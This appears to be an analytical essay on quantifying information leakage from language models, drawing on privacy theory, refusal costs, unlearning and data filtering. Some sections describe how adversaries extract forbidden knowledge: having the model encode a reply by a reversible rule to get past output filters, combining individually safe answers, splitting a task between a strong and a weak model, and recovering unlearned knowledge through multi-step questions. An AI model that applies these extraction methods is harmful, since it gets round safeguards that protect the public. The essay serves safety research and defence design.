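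*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* also states two assumptions that hazardous knowledge rarely satisfies. The adversary must know the secret's length, and the instructions must name the value to be protected. A general instruction to be discreet gave the adversary no usable information. Safety training is usually closer to a general instruction, since it teaches a model to avoid whole subjects. The 82% figure is therefore strong evidence that passwords and personal data can leak from a model's instructions, but only weak evidence that harmless conversation leaks dangerous expertise.

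A provider could remove this difference by mistake if it listed specific dangerous facts in the model's instructions and told the model never to mention them. Those facts would then become secrets of the kind both studies tested. A rule that names only the general subject would avoid this.

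## Background knowledge and the limits of any guarantee

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius set out the strongest promise that a census office could make: its published figures should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not have learned without them. Write *s* for a fact about the individual, *y* for the published figures and *z* for everything else a reader knows. Dalenius's goal is then

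p(*s* | *y*, *z*) = p(*s* | *z*), for every *s*, *y* and *z*.

An AI provider would like to promise the same about a forbidden answer, so that leakage would be zero for every user, whatever they already knew.

Statisticians doubted early on that an office could keep such a promise and still publish anything. Dalenius belonged to the subcommittee that wrote the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978). The subcommittee warned that eliminating all risk would curtail the release of statistics, perhaps completely, because almost any table narrows the possibilities for people known to belong to the group it describes. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that the goal cannot be achieved.

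### A harmless fact that completes a disclosure

Dwork and Naor (2010) give the full argument in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who hears that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman learns little without knowing that average, but can work out her exact height once the database supplies it. This is true even if Gross is not in the database, so deleting her record would not help.

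The general theorem rests on four premises:

1. The release is useful, meaning that it reliably tells readers things they could not have predicted. An office that publishes nothing, or random numbers, escapes the argument.
2. There is something to disclose. Someone who holds the whole database can almost always find a fact in it that would count as a disclosure.
3. The release does not give that fact away by itself.
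4. Readers may have any background knowledge, including a note from someone who has seen the database.

Dwork and Naor show that a suitable note then always exists. Its writer looks up the sensitive fact and works out what readers will learn from the release. The writer derives a string of random-looking digits from this new information, subtracts them from the digits of the sensitive fact, and puts only the difference in the note. The difference looks random to anyone without the release, but a reader with the release can derive the same digits, add them back and recover the fact.

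Suppose the secret code is 11 and the release contains an unpredictable number, 14. The note then contains 13, because 14 + 13 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 16. As in the earlier trick, the code is stored as two numbers, but the provider now has a good reason to publish one of them.

For a 20-bit secret, it is enough that no particular set of published answers has a probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, a condition that a page of unpredictable figures easily meets. Suppose the database contains such a secret 99% of the time, and the release alone reveals it at most 1% of the time. A reader with both the note and the release learns the secret at least 99% of the time, while the best possible reader with only the note learns it at most about 1.1% of the time.

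Adding noise to the release does not make the goal achievable if readers still learn most of the answers. The writer can run the noisy process to get a typical result, then use an error-correcting code so that a reader whose result differs slightly still derives the same digits. This version requires a release with more unpredictable content.

Encryption meets a goal much like Dalenius's because, as Dwork and Naor explain, the recipient of a message has a key and an eavesdropper does not. A public database has no key to separate the analyst from the adversary. AI providers have the same difficulty with dual-intent questions, since a trainee nurse and a swindler who ask about empathy receive the same advice.

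Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", which is fair. They prove that a damaging background fact exists for every useful release, but the fact has to fit that release, and their proof doesn't show how often people come across one. They conclude that any discussion of disclosure has to deal with background knowledge, not that limiting disclosure is pointless.

### No free lunch

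Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala showed in 2011 that an adversary doesn't need the note if they have the right belief about how the data arose. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that nobody can guarantee both privacy and usefulness without some assumption about how the data arose. Machanavajjhala taught the theorem in his 2012 lecture slides, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, alongside the case for privacy definitions that suit a particular field.

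Suppose a sensitive fact has *k* possible values, and take *k* possible databases, one for each value. If a reader of the release can recognise each of these databases with probability at least 1 − ε, then there is a prior under which all *k* values are equally likely before the release, but the reader can guess the right one with probability at least 1 − ε afterwards. This prior gives each of the *k* databases probability 1/*k* and every other database probability 0. A reader with this prior who recognises the database also learns the sensitive fact.

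A release avoids this only if readers cannot tell apart any two databases with different sensitive values. But then they can hardly tell apart two databases with the same sensitive value either, since both must look like a third database with a different value. The release would therefore look much the same whatever the data were, which makes it useless.

Suppose a model will tell anyone the number of tomorrow's first bus, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15. One user correctly believes that whoever set the secret code copied this number from the bus timetable. The model's answer gives this user all four bits of the code, although neither the question nor the answer mentions it.

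The provider can rule this out only by assuming something about its users. In the table, the code really was copied from the timetable. A user has some degree of confidence in this and otherwise considers all sixteen codes equally likely.

| What the provider assumes about every user | Highest IIL of naming the bus (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user's confidence | 4 |
| At most 50% sure that the code was copied | 1.64 |
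| At most 10% sure | 0.21 |
| Considers the code and the bus unrelated | 0 |

An assumption about how the data arose therefore restricts the adversary's prior. The stronger the restriction, the more the provider can safely say. If the provider is right that no user connects the code with the timetable, it can name the bus to everyone. A user with a mistaken hunch is less of a concern, because learning the bus would only make that user confident in a wrong code. But the provider has to know what the correct hunches are in order to exclude them.

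Later privacy definitions make such assumptions explicit. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues) relies on what the adversary does not know about the data. *Pufferfish* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala) leaves the choice of assumptions to experts in the relevant field, who often have no training in privacy. Differential privacy avoids this choice by limiting only how much one person's record can affect the output.

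### From databases to hazardous knowledge

The no-free-lunch argument applies to language models almost unchanged. If the set of priors in the definition of expected IIL includes every possible belief about how permitted replies relate to the forbidden answer, it includes the belief that the first bus has one specific number if the forbidden answer is true and another if it is false. A user with this belief learns whether the forbidden answer is true when the model gives the bus's number.

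By the user's average, naming the bus then has the same expected IIL as stating the forbidden answer. Any limit low enough to prohibit any answer therefore also prohibits an exact answer about the bus. At a limit of 0.05 bits, randomised response could answer the bus question only about one time in eleven. Glukhov and colleagues' guarantee is therefore useful only if the provider leaves some priors out of the set.

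That conclusion is mathematical, but whether real adversaries hold such beliefs about dangerous subjects is an empirical question. An adversary is unlikely to connect a dangerous process with a bus timetable. A more plausible case is a chemist who has narrowed a question down to two explanations, each predicting a different boiling point. The chemist could then find the answer in any handbook, or by asking any model that answers basic chemistry questions.

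Dwork and Naor's theorem also applies formally, because its "database" can be any collection of facts and its "disclosure" any forbidden conclusion. However, the proof requires a note from someone who already knows the forbidden answer, and that person could just pass the answer on. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about an adversary who has to rely on textbooks. The practical worry is that ordinary facts will serve the same purpose as the note, as the remark about Gross's height does. Glukhov and colleagues argue for this by analogy with privacy research, where attackers defeated anonymisation by combining the data with other sources. The analogy is good, but they do not prove that dangerous knowledge behaves the same way.

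Glukhov and colleagues (2023) proved an impossibility result about filters that read only a language model's output. They assume that the model can rewrite its reply by any reversible rule the user gives it, and that a rewritten text counts as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the recipient can undo the rule. Suppose a user asks for a secret code and tells the model to subtract 4 from it. If the model replies "7", the user learns that the code is 11. For any other number, there is a rule that would turn 11 into that number. A filter that has to allow for every rule the user might know must therefore block all numbers or none, and the proof extends this to all texts up to a given length.

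The background knowledge here is the rule for decoding the reply. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the user normally has to tell the model the rule, and a provider that reads the instructions can often decode the reply too. Glukhov and colleagues point out that no general method can determine what every possible program does, but they acknowledge that this classic result assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real systems.

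### Other models and public sources

A user's final belief in the forbidden answer depends on everything they have learned. The total gain, measured by the log-ratio, is the sum of what public sources, other companies' models and this provider's model each add in turn, and the provider controls only what its own model adds.

Suppose a provider never lets a user gain more than one bit of information about the code. A user who finds two of the code's four binary digits in a library and gets a third from another company's model has a 1/2 chance of guessing the code. The one bit that the provider allows can then supply the last digit. The provider has kept its promise, but the user's chance of guessing the code has risen from 1/16 to certainty. Two companies can even reveal the code together without either one leaking anything to a user who knows nothing else about it, if one model states the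 14 and the other states the 13.

Jones and colleagues measured how much a safe model can add to a weak one. One of their tests covered 300 combinations of program and security flaw, and for each the adversary wanted a working program with that flaw. A leading model wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and a weak open model then added it. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Each weak model was tested alone in two ways, and the table gives the better result.

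| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

GPT-4 judged the programs and no security expert checked them, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The gain for Mixtral could be due to chance, but the gain for Llama is far too large for that. Splitting the task does not by itself explain Llama's gain, because Llama did hardly better when it carried out both steps itself.

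If an adversary switched from Llama to Mistral, Opus's contribution would fall by more than a third, but the adversary would succeed more often. A provider that tracked only its own model's contribution would record this as an improvement.

The same can happen as public knowledge grows. Suppose a policy always states the code. Over several years, the public narrows the possibilities from sixteen to four, then two, then one, at which point even people who never asked know the code. The policy's IIL falls from 4 bits to 2, then 1, then 0, although the provider has changed nothing and everybody who asks still ends up with the code.

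Partial answers can leak more as public knowledge grows, just as the hint that the code is at least 8 leaked more to the expert than to the novice. A model that passed its tests at release may therefore become more useful to an adversary when someone else releases a better open model. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations of models as long as a model is in use.

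These changes can happen quickly. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, put open models about four months behind closed ones. If the same lag held for a dangerous subject, a closed model's refusals would delay an adversary by about four months. After that, an open model would supply the same knowledge, so the measured leakage of the closed model's answers would fall. Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The lag for a particular subject could be longer or shorter than the lag in general ability.

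### What a limit on one provider's contribution is good for

Dwork and Naor describe how Dwork and Frank McSherry replaced the absolute promise with a relative one. Under the relative promise, a harmful disclosure may still happen, but a person's decision to join the database will hardly affect its probability. The blog post *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015) presents this as a question of what responsibility and liability a data holder can reasonably bear. In its example, a leak from elsewhere combines with a charity's published figures to compromise a donor's privacy. Another charity publishes the same figures, and the compromise does not depend on whether the donor gave to the first charity.

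An AI provider can defend a limit on its own contribution in the same way. It cannot withdraw textbooks or other companies' models, so when it decides whether to release a model, or which of two response policies to use, it should ask what difference its choice makes. The same comparison matters when a court decides whether a company's answers contributed to a harm.

Comparing one model's answer with what users can get elsewhere is the wrong test for decisions that cover several providers. Suppose three companies' models all state the code. If one company withdraws the answer, users can still get it from the other two, so each company can correctly conclude that its own answer adds nothing. If all three withdraw it, a newcomer's chance of getting the code right falls from 1 to 1/16. A government considering an industry-wide rule should therefore measure the combined effect of all three models'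 answers.

Anyone preparing for an attack needs to know everything the adversary knows, whatever the source. For example, if the code to a lock is already public, the owner should change the code even if every provider's measured leakage is zero.

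## The cost to benign users

If a policy forbids a model from revealing the code to a lock, the model will refuse both a thief and an owner who has forgotten the code, because they ask the same question. A user who asks about something else may lose nothing. There is an information-theoretic limit on how much a benign user can still learn, and it depends on how much their question overlaps with the forbidden one.

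### What a limit on leakage leaves

Write *S* for the forbidden matter, *B* for the answer to the benign question and *Y* for the replies. Suppose the replies may carry at most ε bits of mutual information about *S*. The chain rule gives

I(*B*; *Y*) ≤ I(*B*, *S*; *Y*) = I(*S*; *Y*) + I(*B*; *Y* | *S*) ≤ ε + H(*B* | *S*).

The first step holds because the replies contain at least as much information about *S* and *B* together as about either alone. In the last step, the replies reveal at most ε bits about *S*, and once *S* is known, they can reveal no more about *B* than the uncertainty that remains. A benign user can therefore learn at most ε bits plus the part of their question that the forbidden matter does not determine.

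The table applies this to three benign questions, each with sixteen equally likely answers, when the policy may leak 0.5 bits about the secret code.

| Benign question | Part that the code does not determine (bits) | Most the user can learn (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The number of tomorrow's first bus, which is unrelated to the code | 4 | 4 |
| A locker number that shares three of its four binary digits with the code | 1 | 1.5 |
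| The code itself | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula gives 4.5 bits for the bus, but the question contains only four bits, so this user loses nothing under the limit. For the locker number, a policy can reach the maximum by always giving the unshared digit and the other three one time in six.

The bound comes from Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, who also showed what separates a policy from the maximum:

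I(*B*; *Y*) = I(*S*; *Y*) + H(*B* | *S*) − H(*B* | *S*, *Y*) − I(*S*; *Y* | *B*).

A policy falls short of the maximum if its replies would leave someone who knew the secret unsure of the benign answer, or if they reveal something about the secret that doesn't help answer the benign question. When the benign answer fully determines the secret, some policy can always reach the maximum.

Other cases can be much worse. Suppose a user wants to know how one committee member voted, and the provider must reveal nothing about another member's vote. The two members agree 90% of the time, and each is equally likely to vote either way. The bound is 0.47 bits, but the exact result that Zamani and colleagues give for this case is 0.2 bits. The provider can achieve this by looking at both votes, answering whenever they differ, and answering one time in nine when they agree. A provider that cannot see the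 protected vote can tell the user nothing about the requested one, because any hint about one vote is also a hint about the other.

### Permitted conclusions

Glukhov and colleagues adapted this bound to expected IIL, which counts only the forbidden answers. Their Theorem 5.4 therefore has an extra term for what the replies reveal about permitted answers to the harmful question:

I(*B*; *Y*) ≤ ε + H(*B* | *S*) + (information about permitted answers).

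The full theorem takes the lowest value of the last two terms over all harmful questions and all priors in the provider's set. The proof uses the same chain rule, so it holds only if the benign user and the adversary share one set of probabilities.

The extra term can be very large. Suppose only the code 11 is forbidden and a policy reveals the code to everyone. A user who starts with sixteen equally likely codes then learns 4 bits. Averaged over those sixteen possibilities, the forbidden code contributes 0.25 bits and the fifteen permitted codes contribute the other 3.75. With ε at 0.05, the theorem therefore guarantees only that a user who asks for the code learns at most 3.8 of the 4 bits.

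A policy can get close to this without any measured leakage. Suppose it states the code truthfully unless the code is 11, and then states one of the other fifteen at random. A user who hears "3" gives that code a probability of 15/16 and still gives 11 a probability of 1/16. Expected IIL is zero, and the user learns 3.66 bits on average. But the code really is 11, so everyone who asks gets a false answer. The theorem's measure of utility misses this because, like the user's average of leakage, it includes the fifteen codes that the provider knows are wrong.

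The bound becomes stricter when few permitted answers remain. For someone who has narrowed the code down to 10 or 11, the extra term is at most 0.5 bits, so with ε at 0.05 the bound is 0.55 bits out of the 1 bit in question. If every answer is forbidden, the extra term disappears and the original bound applies. Glukhov and colleagues say that making an adversary more confident in a permitted belief "may be challenging", depending on the priors. It is easy when users start out ignorant, and the theorem then hardly constrains anything.

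They also conclude that effective defences inevitably reduce utility for benign users. The theorem supports this for questions that overlap heavily with forbidden information, but it does not show that defences must make answers to unrelated questions less useful.

### Finding the most useful answers

An upper bound does not tell a provider what to say. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, treated the choice of replies as an optimisation problem. The privacy funnel looks for the replies that leak the least about the secret while still giving the user a required amount, *R*, of useful information:

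minimise I(*S*; *Y*), subject to I(*B*; *Y*) ≥ *R*.

The name contrasts it with the information bottleneck, an earlier method that compresses data while keeping what it reveals about *S*. Zamani and colleagues address the same trade-off by instead holding the leakage fixed and maximising the useful information.

The condition on useful information makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Makhdoumi and colleagues offer a greedy method that begins with a separate reply for every possible answer. At each step it merges the two replies whose merger reduces leakage the most, and it stops when any further merger would leave the user with less than *R*.

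Suppose users may learn anything about the code except whether it is odd. At first, each code has its own reply, which gives 4 useful bits and leaks 1. The method merges an even code with an odd one, such as 10 with 11, so that both get the reply "10 or 11". Each merger reduces both the useful information and the leakage by an eighth of a bit. After four mergers, the replies give 3.5 useful bits and leak 0.5. After eight, they give 3 and leak nothing, which *Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a review of this research, calls perfect privacy. In this example, the method keeps as much useful information as is theoretically possible for the amount leaked at every step, but in general it may not.

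A merged reply is vague but true, and usually more useful than a refusal. Merging 10 with 12 would have been just as vague without protecting anything, so the provider has to choose merges that protect the secret. To do that, it needs to know how often each benign answer occurs with each value of the secret. Makhdoumi and colleagues tested their method on US census data, where such counts exist. For a dangerous process that works in only one way, there is nothing to count, and the provider would have to invent the probabilities.

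Randomised response requires less knowledge from the provider but reduces utility more for benign users. Glukhov and colleagues proved that if the safe string is useless to these users, the method multiplies their expected utility by *t*. With a limit of 0.5 bits of mutual information and a worst question that reveals all four bits of the code, *t* is 1/8. The user then learns an average of 0.5 bits from each of the three questions in the table. That is the most that someone who asks for the code can safely be given, but someone who asks about the bus gets only an eighth of what a better policy could safely give. To avoid this, the provider has to recognise which questions are unrelated to the forbidden information.

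The fraction *t* applies to each reply, so people whose tasks require more answers can lose more. If *t* is 1/8, a user who needs four answers and can ask for each only once will get all four 0.02% of the time. This hinders an adversary who needs four answers, but it also hinders students and researchers who need to combine answers.

### Many benign users for each adversary

Whether a refusal policy is justified depends on how many benign users there are for each adversary. Suppose that 10,000 people ask a question for good reasons and one asks for a bad one. The answer saves each benign user an hour and raises the adversary's chance of causing serious harm by one in a thousand. Refusing everybody loses benign users 10,000 hours and prevents, on average, a thousandth of the harm. It is therefore worthwhile only if the harm is worse than the loss of 10 million hours, or 125 working lives of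 80,000 hours each.

The table shows the same break-even point, in working lives, for other assumptions.

| Benign users per adversary | Answer adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of harm | Answer adds 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,500 | 125,000 |

By this estimate, a provider should answer the question about empathy, even though some who ask it may be swindlers. A fraud that costs a victim several years' income is a serious harm, but far less than 125 working lives. An attack that could kill thousands of people exceeds that threshold and would justify refusal even if benign users lost a great deal. A provider should therefore set different limits for different harms, as the definition of an information censorship mechanism permits.

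Randomised response does not change the break-even point. Answering one question in five removes 80% of the benefit and 80% of the added risk, so it is worse than refusing everybody when refusal is worthwhile and worse than answering everybody when it is not. A random policy can beat both extremes when the adversary needs several answers and a benign user needs only one. With *t* at 0.2, an adversary who needs four answers gets all of them 0.16% of the time, while a benign user gets the one answer they need 20% of the time. But this advantage disappears if the adversary can keep asking.

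The calculation is crude. A provider sees the questions but not the purposes behind them, so it has to guess both the number of adversaries and the added risk. If another company's model gives the same answer, a refusal prevents less harm, but it also delays a benign user by only the minute it takes to ask elsewhere. Counting hours also treats all losses as interchangeable, although a patient who can't find out whether a symptom is urgent may suffer harm much worse than lost time.

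The share of benign users refused is easier to improve than the other numbers in the calculation. If the provider could refuse 90% of adversaries and only 1% of benign users, the loss would fall from 10,000 hours to 100, and the break-even harm from 125 working lives to 1.4. More than 99% of the people refused would still be benign. The provider cannot separate the two groups this well from the text of dual-intent questions alone, so it needs information about the person.

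### Different policies for verified users

With verified access, a provider checks who some of its users are and applies a more generous policy to them. In randomised response terms, *t* could be 1 for verified researchers and 0 for everyone else. An adversary with a 2% chance of passing the check would then get the answer 2% of the time, while verified researchers would always get it. A policy that treats all users alike would have to give adversaries and researchers the answer at the same rate.

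The benefit of verification depends on how many benign users can pass it and how much they gain from the answer. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 benign users can pass. If every user gains an hour from the answer, verification recovers only 20% of the lost benefit. If the verified users are professionals who gain ten hours each, and the rest still gain one, it recovers 20,000 of 28,000 hours, or 71%. Verification therefore suits specialised laboratory questions better than questions about empathy, where benign users may have no credentials to show.

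*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of models trained without certain dangerous knowledge, suggests a technical form of this idea in a footnote but does not test it. The provider could keep that knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only when helping trusted users. Untrusted users would then be talking to a model that lacks the knowledge, so a jailbreak could not extract it.

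Verification also has limits. Leakage measures show that a partial answer can leak more to a verified expert than to a novice, and verified users can pass answers on or lose control of their accounts. A provider should still record what each verified user has received, which is easier than with anonymous accounts because opening a second verified account is hard.

### Removing the knowledge

A model cannot leak information that neither it nor its context contains. If the only information the model has about the code is that it is 8 or more, users can get at most one bit about the code from it, however many questions they ask or accounts they open. Removing knowledge therefore prevents users from piecing it together from individually safe answers, which most response policies fail to do. But everyone loses access to that knowledge, including people who need it for good reasons.

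Glukhov and colleagues measured both effects on Llama 3.1 70B, in the unlearned version that they used in their experiments:

| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, all subjects | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry only | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge | 82.4% | 76.0% |

Guessing scores about 25% on these tests. Unlearning removed about 70% of the model's advantage over guessing on WMDP and 11% on MMLU. The MMLU figure somewhat overstates the unintended loss, because MMLU includes subjects such as virology that overlap with the knowledge targeted for removal. The chemistry score is clearer evidence of a side effect, because it fell by 10 points even though Glukhov and colleagues applied unlearning only to biology and computer security texts. They had not tuned the procedure for this model, so a better-tuned version might do less damage.

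A general test such as MMLU can also miss narrow losses, so a provider that reports only an MMLU score has not shown that a biology student will get correct answers. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) therefore builds test questions from keywords in the unlearned material to find harmless knowledge that was lost along with the dangerous knowledge.

Filtering the training data avoids the need to remove knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out texts related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models scored close to chance on one form of the biology test, with no observed loss in unrelated subjects. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not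 fully restore the knowledge, whereas earlier methods failed much sooner. But even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the original biology test, so these results are weak evidence about models that know far more.

Filtering can also be more selective, removing individual words and parts of words from training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trying to preserve knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, their method damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did. With this filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about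 1/30.

Rathi and Radford also asked the models medical questions that consumers often search for. The token-filtered models' answers were four times less relevant and coherent, and were correct a tenth as often. The researchers intended this, since they were trying to remove medical knowledge, but it also shows what ordinary users would lose if a provider defined a dangerous subject too broadly. Performance on general instructions hardly changed, so the loss fell almost entirely on people who needed the removed subject.

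The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, but filtering a broad area also removes more of what benign users want. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in chosen parameters, which the provider can then remove. When used to remove biology learned from Wikipedia, this method kept more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of biology removed, but it made training less efficient.

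### Reasoning and web access

Removing a secret from a model limits leakage only if the model cannot derive the secret from what remains. Suppose a provider deletes the four-bit code 11 but leaves the numbers 14 and 13, which add up to 11 modulo 16. A model that can do this sum can still recover the whole code. To prevent this, the provider must also delete one of the two numbers, even though benign users may want it. As models get better at reasoning, more combinations of harmless facts are enough to reconstruct a dangerous one, so the provider must remove more information that benign users may want.

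There is some evidence of this in unlearned models. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five methods, including RMU, the one used on Llama. In most of the models, the deleted knowledge was easier to recover with questions that required several steps of reasoning than with direct questions. The study suggests that unlearning blocks the direct route to a fact but leaves the related knowledge in place. This may help explain why combining answers worked about as well against the unlearned Llama as against the original.

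A model trained on filtered data never learned the fact directly, so it is in a better position. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passed a filter. It notes that models have been surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from its parts.

Web access weakens the limit more directly, because it puts the missing information back into the model's context. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models performed well. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped them from using the passage. But no defence the researchers tested withstood further training combined with the passage.

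They argue that a model with a search tool probably adds little in such cases, because a person could do the search without it. This is true of facts that anyone can find and understand, but less convincing when the person doesn't know what to look for or can't follow the source. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices did far better with language models than with the internet alone, which suggests that a model's explanations can matter even when the information is public.

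### When protection produces falsehoods

The calculations so far assume that a benign user who loses an answer gets nothing in its place. Some protections produce a false answer instead, which can be worse. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measures this for models trained with differential privacy.

Researchers trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. The model then wrote articles from their titles, and an automated system counted the share of claims that the real articles supported.

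| Training | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the new articles | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Differential privacy removed most of the gain from the new articles. The differences were small, and the difference for AI articles at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. Human raters saw a larger effect in the better half of a sample of AI articles, where the share of supported claims fell from 54% to 32% at ε = 16. Even ε = 8 is a weak guarantee, because it allows the odds between two neighbouring datasets to change by a factor of about 3,000.

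Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's probability over more possible next words, which makes false continuations more likely. The models wrote incorrect facts in place of the ones they had failed to learn, and often repeated the same errors.

The experiment added noise during training, so it does not measure the effect of adding noise to individual answers. But it shows that protecting information can make a model's answers less truthful without reducing their content. A benign user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a fluent false answer may act on it. Randomised response would therefore harm benign users more than the fraction *t* suggests if the safe string were a plausible falsehood.

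Filtering carries the same risk, since a model without medical knowledge may still try to answer medical questions. Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models could learn to refuse such questions, and did so more reliably than an unfiltered model.

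## Alternatives to counting bits

A computer picks a secret number of 64 binary digits at random. An all-or-nothing program outputs the number if it is a multiple of 8, and outputs 1 otherwise. A nine-digit program always outputs the last nine binary digits. Measured by mutual information, the all-or-nothing program leaks 8.17 bits and the nine-digit program leaks 9, so a limit of 8.5 bits would allow the first program and forbid the second. Yet a person who sees the all-or-nothing program's output can name the secret about one time in eight. The nine-digit program leaves 55 digits unknown, so a guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵.

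Geoffrey Smith published this example in 2009, and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (Ngo and Huisman, 2013) gives the figures. The 8.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program are an average. The program reveals all 64 bits one time in eight, which contributes 8 bits to the average. Otherwise it reveals only that the number is not a multiple of 8, which contains 0.19 bits of information. IIL ranks the two programs correctly if it counts only the true number, because it weights each gain by the final belief. It averages 8 bits for the all-or-nothing program and almost nothing for the nine-digit one.

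### The chance of one correct guess

Smith's remedy was to measure the adversary's chance of naming the secret in a single guess. The best guess is always the likeliest value, so the chance before and after a reply is

V = maxₓ p(*x*) and V′ = Σ_y p(*y*) maxₓ p(*x* | *y*).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂(V′/V), where V and V′ are the chances of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the program's output. The all-or-nothing program raises this chance from 2⁻⁶⁴ to just over 2⁻³, so it leaks 61 bits, while the nine-digit program leaks 9.

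For the sixteen-value code, asking whether it is 11 and asking whether it is odd both raise the chance of opening the lock in one attempt from 1/16 to 1/8. Each question therefore has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit, although the mutual information is 0.34 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. The equal leakage is correct for a lock that allows one attempt, where a rare certainty helps as much as a frequent small improvement. Ngo and Huisman consider a similar result counter-intuitive, because a failed password attempt leaves an attacker almost where he started, while a question that halves the possibilities always helps. Their intuition fits a lock that allows more attempts. With two, the chance of opening it is 3/16 after asking whether the code is 11 and 4/16 after asking whether it is odd.

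*Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) points out that a different prior can also reverse Smith's ranking. If the adversary already knows that the number is not a multiple of 8, the all-or-nothing program always outputs 1 and reveals nothing, while the nine-digit program still helps the adversary.

### The number of guesses

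An adversary who can test guesses freely cares how many guesses it will take to find the secret. Massey (1994) proved in *Guessing and Entropy* that a secret with an entropy of H bits, where H is at least 2, takes an average of at least 2ᴴ/4 + 1 guesses. For the four-bit code, this lower bound is 5 and the actual average is 8.5.

Massey also proved that entropy sets no upper limit on the average number of guesses. The result of a fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and takes 1.5 guesses on average. A secret could instead have a million possible values, where one has a probability of 99.98% and the others share the rest equally. That secret would have less than 0.007 bits of entropy but take 101 guesses on average, because one time in 5,000 the adversary would have to try about half a million values.

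The second secret is still less safe than the coin toss, because an adversary guesses it at the first attempt 99.98% of the time. Here the low entropy is the better warning, and the average number of guesses is misleading. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) reject the average in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* because it can make an obviously insecure system look secure. Smith's programs confirm the problem. The all-or-nothing program cuts the average number of guesses by only 23%, while the nine-digit program divides it by 512.

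*Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) measures leakage by the average number of guesses an adversary needs. The leakage is the factor by which a reply can reduce that average, for whichever property of the secret gives the largest reduction. This measure suits an adversary who will keep guessing until they succeed, but not one who will give up early.

### What a guess is worth

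Min-entropy leakage assumes that only the exact secret has any value. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst decide instead. A gain function g(*w*, *x*) states what the adversary gains by making the guess *w* when the secret is *x*. The adversary picks the guess with the highest expected gain:

V_g = max_w Σₓ p(*x*) g(*w*, *x*).

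The leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the average V_g after a reply to V_g before it. If the gain is 1 for guessing the exact secret and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage.

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. The last binary digit of the secret code identifies the door, and the other three digits give the paint colour. A user may open one door, and gains 1 if the prize is behind it and 0 otherwise.

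| What the policy reveals | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Chance of the prize | Leakage under the gain function (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The three colour digits | 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The door digit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A limit of 2 bits on mutual information, or on min-entropy leakage, would block the three worthless digits and let the decisive one through.

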